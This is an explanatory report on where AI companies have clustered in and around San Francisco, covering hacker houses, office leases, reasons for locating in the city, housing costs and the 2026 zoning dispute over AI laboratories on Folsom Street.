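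AGI House, named after artificial general intelligence, is best known for hackathons, where teams build a working program in a day or a weekend. Its best-known site is a mansion in Hillsborough, a wealthy suburb about fifteen miles south of San Francisco, although people often list AGI House as part of Cerebral Valley. Gloria Felicia, a hackathon winner, planned to open a separate AGI House for women in Hayes Valley in April 2023.

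A hacker house can close when its lease ends or its organisers lose interest, so lists from 2023 are a poor guide to which houses are open in 2026.

### Was Hayes Valley ever the centre?

Hayes Valley was never the centre of San Francisco's AI industry by number of employees. When Yang posted in January 2023, OpenAI had about 400 people based in the Mission, according to CoStar News. Anthropic, whose office was in Jackson Square, had a team of about 160 that year. Housing both companies' staff with one person in each bedroom would have taken more than 26 houses the size of Genesis House.

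Hayes Valley also has little room for offices. It covers less than a fifth of a square mile, and most of its buildings are old houses, flats, shops and restaurants. None of the companies whose leases appear in this section has an office there.

Property firms' lease counts are incomplete, however, because they leave out startups such as two founders working from home. Many of the new AI startups were about that size in early 2023, and some may well have started in or near Hayes Valley. By the time they could afford offices, they usually had to look elsewhere.

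There is much better evidence that Hayes Valley is a social centre. The local news site Mission Local describes people in their early twenties who share kitchens and swap business ideas there. San Jose Inside's *Silicon Valley’s ‘Hard Tech’ Tilts Towards San Francisco* describes it as a place where AI engineers meet over lunch. It also quotes Jasmine Sun, who writes about the city's technology culture, on how important parties, hacker houses and happy hours are to people who want to exchange information.

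Even the social scene had other centres. Founders raising money who wanted somewhere more formal could go to Shack15, a members' club in the Ferry Building on the eastern waterfront.

### The Mission and "the Arena"

In 2023 Y Combinator, which has funded thousands of young companies, moved its headquarters from Mountain View to San Francisco's Pier 70, an old shipyard just south of Mission Bay. Since 2022 its standard deal has been $125,000 for 7% of a company, plus $375,000 that turns into shares on terms set at a later funding round. Founders spend about three months in the programme and find their own housing. The move gave several hundred founders a year a reason to live in the city rather than near Mountain View, and many chose hacker houses.

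By August 2025, when the New York Times wrote about the area, the space between the Mission and Potrero Hill had a nickname too, "the Arena", a reference to the film *Gladiator* and the startups' fierce competition. San Jose Inside reports that OpenAI, the note-taking company Notion and Chroma, which makes databases for AI programs, moved in. OpenAI had left the Pioneer Building for Mission Bay by then, but Thinking Machines Lab was arriving.

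The Arena is more plausibly a business district than Hayes Valley, because companies can use its former factories and warehouses as offices. Its boundaries are as vague as Hayes Valley's. Donnelly includes Harvey, which makes AI software for lawyers, in the Arena, but by April 2026 Harvey was expanding at 201 Third Street in SoMa.

AI companies have also taken an interest in Showplace Square, a district of old warehouses just west of Mission Bay. Airbnb and the games company Zynga had offices there during the last technology boom. Zynga put much of its 185,000-square-foot headquarters up for sublease in 2021 and left the next year, according to GovTech. Together AI, which rents out computing power, and Physical Intelligence, which develops AI for robots, were later among the companies in talks to lease space there.

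### Jackson Square and SoMa

Jackson Square attracts startups that want to be close to their investors and can afford the higher rent. Neely reported that leases there ran from $100 to $140 per square foot a year in spring 2026, while asking rents in SoMa were around $66.

Vacancy in Jackson Square was below 2% before 2020, rose to 29% in 2021 and has only partly fallen back since. Developers can't easily add more space because the district's historic status limits demolition and new building. The floors are also small, so a successful startup can outgrow its building within a year or two, as Anthropic did. Neely found that some companies had already left because they needed more room or couldn't afford the rent.

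SoMa has much more space, and its rents are lower than in the best Financial District towers. Chris Pham, an analyst at the property firm JLL, told CoStar News that startups also like being near the freeways. Flux, whose software helps engineers design circuit boards, took 38,000 square feet at 340 Bryant Street in March 2026. The building had been empty, and its new owner had just bought it for less than $10 million, or about $150 per square foot. At that price, the owner can charge a low rent and still make money.

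LangChain, which makes tools for building AI programs, had 11,800 square feet at 501 Second Street in 2025. About a year later it subleased 70,000 square feet from Sony's games business at 303 Second Street, two blocks away, according to The Real Deal's *SF’s great AI lease-up continues with latest firm growing nearly sixfold* (2026). The sublease covers two of the three floors Sony leased in 2019. LangChain's space grew almost sixfold if it gave up the old office, or about sevenfold if it kept both.

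Startups that grow this fast have changed how companies rent offices. *New generation of AI tenants rewrites culture of office leasing* (Cryan and Neely, 2026) reports that deals can now take less than 30 days, down from six months. Some startups ask for short leases or the right to leave early, in case they fail or outgrow the space. Others rent more space than they need and plan to grow into it.

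Landlords protect themselves with large deposits. A deposit is normally four to six months' rent. But a New York broker told Cryan and Neely that landlords sometimes asked AI startups for three years' rent, and that the startups paid it. For 70,000 square feet at $66 per square foot, the normal deposit would be about $1.5 million to $2.3 million. Three years' rent would be nearly $14 million, which the startup could otherwise spend on staff or computing power.

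## Why the labs chose the city, and what draws them elsewhere

San Francisco's AI companies chose the Bay Area over other regions and the city over Silicon Valley, but explanations often mix up these two choices. Investors, universities and experienced engineers help explain the choice of the Bay Area, but Silicon Valley has them too. The choice of the city seems to have depended on where a few founders already lived and worked. Discounted office space then let their companies grow there very quickly.

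### Why the Bay Area

AI companies in the Bay Area can hire from an unusually large pool of experienced people. The region has about 2% of the country's population but accounted for 13% of American AI job postings, according to Brookings' *Mapping the AI economy* (2025). Brookings, a research institute in Washington, compared 195 metropolitan areas on 14 measures of AI talent, research and business use, and put only San Francisco and San Jose in its top category.

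That result can't explain why a company would pick the city over the valley, since both metropolitan areas did equally well. The metropolitan areas also don't correspond exactly to the city and the valley. Under the federal definition, metropolitan San Francisco includes Menlo Park, where Meta has its headquarters.

Universities would, if anything, favour the valley. Stanford is next to Palo Alto, and Berkeley is across the bay from San Francisco.

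Venture capital is also traditionally centred on the Peninsula, in Menlo Park, although many firms now have offices in the city. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI together raised more than half of all the venture capital invested in California, according to PitchBook figures that Kaufman cites. This is weak evidence that investors determined where the labs are, because by 2026 they would probably have funded either company anywhere. Being near investors matters more to founders who are raising money for the first time.

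California's ban on non-compete agreements helps explain how employees of one lab can go on to start others. In a non-compete, an employee promises not to join or start a rival company for some time after leaving. California has voided nearly all such promises since 1872, so a researcher can leave one lab and start another the next week, as long as they don't take its trade secrets. The law applies statewide, so it doesn't explain why labs chose San Francisco over Palo Alto or Los Angeles.

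### Why San Francisco rather than Silicon Valley

OpenAI's first staff worked in co-founder Greg Brockman's apartment in the Mission before moving into the nearby Pioneer Building at Elon Musk's expense. A dozen researchers could have worked almost anywhere, so Brockman's address and the offer of free space may have been enough to decide the location. Anthropic co-founders Dario and Daniela Amodei grew up in San Francisco and had worked at OpenAI there.

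Cheap offices can't explain why OpenAI originally chose San Francisco. The company was there by the start of 2016, and the city's office vacancy rate was still only 4.7% in 2019. Cheap offices could have made Anthropic's start a little easier, since 29% of Jackson Square's office space was vacant in 2021, but a young company that needs less than 18,000 square feet can usually find it in any city.

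The discounts mattered much more in late 2023, when each company took about thirteen times as much space as it had before. Silicon Valley had bargains then too. Google put nearly 2 million square feet of its offices there up for sublease during the years of remote work and didn't withdraw it until early 2026, Neely reports. OpenAI could probably have found a large sublease in the valley, but cheap space in San Francisco let it grow without making many of its employees move or commute thirty miles or more.

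Companies in both San Francisco and Palo Alto have used recruitment to explain where they are. Property analysts often say that young technology workers prefer city life, which is plausible because Google and Meta opened San Francisco offices to reach them. But xAI told investors that it keeps its researchers in Palo Alto to attract talent. Data on where AI staff live, or which job offers they turn down, would be much better evidence than either claim.

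Long working hours might make the city more attractive. Richard Florida, who studies cities at the University of Toronto, told Business Insider that people at AI companies often work from 9 a.m. to 11 p.m. and need streets that are still lively in the evening (*AI startups are shifting the economic center of gravity of San Francisco*, 2026). That would make a suburban office park less appealing, though a large campus can provide its own restaurants and gyms.

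Florida also said that startups need cheap space they can rearrange and expand quickly, which they won't find in office towers. This applies more to small companies than to the labs. In late 2025, offices in the Design District, around Showplace Square, cost about $60 per square foot, compared with $70 or more in the Financial District and Mission Bay. But Anthropic has since leased an entire tower.

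### What AI companies gain from being neighbours

Agglomeration is economists' term for the gains firms make by locating near each other. Since Alfred Marshall described industrial districts in 1890, economists have usually traced these gains to a shared pool of workers, shared suppliers and the spread of ideas. For startups, suppliers include investors, who provide capital and often advice.

A shared pool of workers lets companies hire quickly and lets people change jobs without moving. It also makes joining a startup less risky, because someone whose company fails can look for work nearby.

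Anthropic's founders could start a rival to OpenAI without leaving San Francisco or losing touch with the people they might want to hire. Dario Amodei, who led research at OpenAI, and Daniela Amodei, another senior executive there, left with several colleagues around the end of 2020 after disagreements about the company's direction. They founded Anthropic in 2021. Mira Murati also left OpenAI and founded Thinking Machines Lab in the city's Mission district.

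The same pool of workers has both helped and hurt OpenAI, since several people who trained there later became its competitors. Workers can change jobs without moving house across much of the Bay Area, not just within San Francisco. Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, put xAI in Palo Alto.

Together AI, which rents out computing power, is an example of a shared supplier. Its chief executive, Vipul Ved Prakash, told Business Insider that many of its customers had moved next to its office in the Design District. At least four other AI companies were in the same building, and Scale AI was within three blocks. The computers can be thousands of miles away, but Prakash said it was easier for engineers from different companies to fix problems together in person.

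The spread of ideas is harder to observe. Geetha Rajan, who works on AI strategy at the software company Freshworks, said that programmers' events often take place in bars near startup offices. But the labs try hard to stop their own ideas from spreading. OpenAI and Google, for example, pulled back from Scale AI after Meta invested in it. Small startups therefore probably gain more from the spread of ideas than the labs do.

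Prakash and Rajan both work in the industry they describe, and neither measured the effect. Ted Egan, the city's chief economist, also told Business Insider that he thought these companies benefited from clustering, but he didn't estimate by how much.

Agglomeration is also a poor explanation of how the cluster started. In 2015 many of the leading AI researchers worked at Google, which was based in Mountain View, and OpenAI hired its first research director, Ilya Sutskever, from there. If OpenAI had mainly wanted to be near other AI researchers, it would have had good reason to start in Silicon Valley. Agglomeration could better explain why companies came to the city after 2022, when OpenAI and Anthropic were already there.

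### Offices outside the city

In February 2026 OpenAI also expanded into Silicon Valley, leasing a five-building campus on Ellis Street in Mountain View with room for 1,800 to 2,200 people. Bisnow's *OpenAI Leases 5-Building Mountain View Office Campus* gives its size as 450,000 square feet, while Malone Méndez's *OpenAI’s Bay Area leasing streak nabs Richmond industrial deal* gives 439,000. The owners had spent two years improving the campus, adding places to eat, a tennis court and a sand volleyball court.

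OpenAI probably chose the valley to recruit experienced engineers who already lived there and didn't want to commute to San Francisco. A shortage of large offices in the city doesn't seem to be the reason. Mission Bay was filling up, but the city government still found an even larger space on Market Street a few months later.

It also leased a 202,400-square-foot industrial building in Richmond, across the bay and north of Berkeley. The site covers nearly 26 acres and is suitable for warehousing and distribution, with hundreds of employees. Few sites in San Francisco are close to that size. The Mountain View and Richmond properties together are more than half the size of OpenAI's offices in the city.

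Neely reports that by July 2026 Databricks was assembling a 635,000-square-foot campus in Sunnyvale, about four times the size of its planned San Francisco headquarters.

These companies no longer move south to Silicon Valley for cheap space. The property firm Colliers put the area's office vacancy rate at 14.1% in the second quarter of 2026, the lowest in the Bay Area, and only 1.3 million square feet was available for sublease, the least since 2016. Some AI companies also need buildings made for hardware. *AI chipmaker grabs 80K sf in Milpitas* (The Real Deal, 2026) reports that Etched, a San Jose company that designs AI chips, took 80,000 square feet of research space in nearby Milpitas, and describes tenants competing for buildings with a large electricity supply.

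Anthropic's largest office outside San Francisco will be in New York, where it has leased all 466,000 square feet of 330 Hudson Street. It previously had 15,000 square feet in the city. The Real Deal reported in July 2026 that the company planned to double its New York staff to 1,000 by the end of the year, and that the building could hold 1,700. Several tenants have to leave first, which may delay the move.

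Both labs are expanding around Seattle too. OpenAI leased another 223,130 square feet in Bellevue, more than quadrupling its space there. Anthropic has been adding offices near Seattle's Lake Union, according to Seattle DJC's *Anthropic expands footprint at Dexter Yard* (2026). Anthropic also announced an expansion in Cambridge, Massachusetts, home of Harvard and MIT, according to Petersen's *Anthropic announces expansion in Cambridge after ex-employee critsizes AI companies* (2026).

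Both companies added these offices without moving their headquarters. New York, Seattle and Cambridge already had many technology workers, so the labs are probably opening offices there to hire people who won't move to San Francisco. If so, a shared pool of workers draws the labs to these cities, just as one helps keep them in San Francisco.

### House prices and rents

The median price of a single-family house in San Francisco rose 29% in a year, to $2.39 million in October 2026, according to figures Kaufman cites from the estate agency Compass. Forty homes sold for more than $5 million that month, the most in about thirty years of records. Some technology employees were borrowing against shares in private companies to make cash offers.

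The number of homes sold for at least $1 million over the asking price also rose, from eight in the first half of 2025 to 144 in the first half of 2026, according to *SF brokers have a new question for homebuyers* (Neely, 2026). Sellers can set a low asking price to attract more bids, so these figures exaggerate the change in home values, but such a large jump is hard to explain without much stronger demand.

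Rents rose by more than 25% in a year, and a typical one-bedroom flat cost more than $4,000 a month by September 2026, according to *SF Mayor Declares Rent Emergency, Announces Several Tenant Protection Proposals* (Maxwell, 2026). At that rate, a new tenant in a $4,000 flat would pay nearly $10,000 a year more than they would have a year earlier. The city's rent control limits increases for existing tenants in most older buildings, so newcomers, including the young programmers that startups want to hire, feel the rise most.

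Mayor Daniel Lurie declared a "rent emergency" on 10 September and proposed six laws, along with more than $30 million for legal help and rent assistance. One would limit how much landlords can raise rents at once when they use increases saved up from earlier years. None of the measures Maxwell describes would add homes. Kaufman points out that AI companies can add jobs within months, while new housing takes years.

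*Lurie declares ‘rent emergency’ as S.F. rents spike due to AI boom* (Gilman, 2026) links the rise in rents to the AI industry. The timing and the cash offers from technology employees are consistent with that link. But San Francisco had a housing shortage long before the boom, and even a modest number of well-paid newcomers can push up rents when few flats are available.

### The dispute over 2000 Folsom Street

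In late November 2026 Anthropic leased 98,000 square feet at 2000–2040 Folsom Street, a former food factory in the Mission, Maxwell reports. The company reportedly wants it for a research and development laboratory. The building is in a district that San Francisco reserves for "production, distribution and repair" (PDR), which includes food manufacturing, car repair and furniture making.

PDR zoning protects these businesses from tenants who could pay more for the same land. The strictest rules keep out housing, large offices and large shops but allow laboratories. The planning code defines a laboratory as space meant mainly for scientific research, including engineering and development. An AI company that couldn't open a large office in a PDR building may therefore be able to open a laboratory there.

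An AI laboratory can look a lot like an office. In *Interim Zoning Controls* (2025), the San Francisco Board of Supervisors, the city's elected legislature, complained that some research companies in PDR districts mostly did office work and that others misused space approved for laboratories. *Keep Anthropic out of the Mission*, by the local branch of the Democratic Socialists of America, calls this a loophole.

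Jackie Fielder, the supervisor for the Mission, first tried to restrict laboratories in 2025, after the delivery company DoorDash leased a nearby site to test drones. Garry Tan, the head of Y Combinator, accused the city of trying to ban research and development. That December, the board unanimously passed a much narrower version that required a special permit only for outdoor engineering and development laboratories, Mission Local (2025) reported. The political group GrowSF argued in *Fielder tries, and fails, to ban research labs in the Mission* (2025) that this version would regulate nothing new. But a committee had kept a copy of the original proposal pending, according to the San Francisco Board of Supervisors' *Land Use and Transportation Committee Meeting Minutes* (2025). Fielder brought it back in 2026.

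The revived proposal also covers indoor laboratories, except chemical and biological ones. A company would need permission from the Planning Commission, which would hold a public hearing and decide whether the laboratory was "necessary or desirable" for the neighbourhood. This would make approval slower and less certain, but would not ban AI laboratories.

On 7 December 2026 the board's land use committee sent the proposal to the full board (Waldron, 2026, *S.F. supervisors move to regulate AI labs*). *SF Supervisors Advance AI Lab Zoning Rules Despite Industry Pushback* (Focal News, 2026) reports that the vote was 3–0, but that one of the three, Matt Dorsey, said he would oppose the proposal at the full board's vote, expected on 15 December. Reports differ on how long the rules would last. Before the hearing, Maxwell said they would last 18 months, while Focal News gave an end date of December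 2027, about a year after the committee's vote.

Anthropic's lease may not exempt it from new rules. DoorDash had already leased its site when the board passed the 2025 rules, but still had to seek a permit for outdoor testing. Whether Anthropic is exempt could depend largely on which city approvals it has when any new rules take effect.

Fielder's main argument is about jobs. PDR businesses employ many people without degrees and generally pay them more than shops do. PDR jobs peaked in the 1970s at about 165,000, a third of the city's total. By 2018 they had fallen to about 103,000, or 14%, according to a Planning Department report that Focal News cites, and the supervisors' 2025 resolution put the latest share at 10%. Fielder doubts that AI laboratories would employ many of the working-class residents who are struggling to stay in the Mission.

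Dorsey replied that research was driving much of San Francisco's recovery. He said companies facing new barriers would go to South San Francisco, a separate city just down the peninsula, or leave the state. GrowSF had described the 2025 proposal as an attempt to discourage innovation and new jobs.

PDR employment had been falling for decades before the AI boom, so AI companies can't have caused most of the decline, and keeping them out wouldn't bring the factories back. But the supervisors attribute part of the loss to high rents and competition for land, and a company as rich as Anthropic could easily outbid a food manufacturer or a repair shop. Anthropic seems unlikely to leave San Francisco over Folsom Street, because the building is only about a tenth the size of its downtown offices. A startup building robots would have more reason to go elsewhere, since it can't simply move into an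 office tower.

### How much the city gains

AI companies have filled offices much faster than they have created jobs in San Francisco. Egan told Business Insider in March 2026 that technology job listings in the city were at about half their pre-pandemic level. He wasn't sure that the AI boom was helping the local economy as much as earlier technology booms had.

The labs' local workforces are still small compared with the nearly 470,000 people who commuted into the city in 2019. Even if OpenAI has reached the 4,000 employees it promised, it and Anthropic, which has an estimated 2,750, together employ fewer than 7,000 people, less than 2% of that number.

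Egan attributes this to the unusually large share of their money that AI companies spend on computing. When a lab raises a billion dollars, much of it may go to chip makers and data centres far from San Francisco. Earlier startups spent a larger share on salaries, and their employees spent some of that pay in local shops and restaurants. Rajan said that technology companies used to boast about hiring thousands of people, but a startup with ten employees can now make millions of dollars.

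Job listings are an imperfect measure because they cover the whole technology industry, so cuts at other companies could hide growth in AI hiring. Egan also spoke before Anthropic's largest increase in staff. There are some signs of extra local spending. Sales tax revenue in the Mission grew by 8% in 2025, though Egan doubted that AI startups were the cause. DoorDash reported that weekday lunch deliveries to San Francisco workplaces rose by 15.7% that year.
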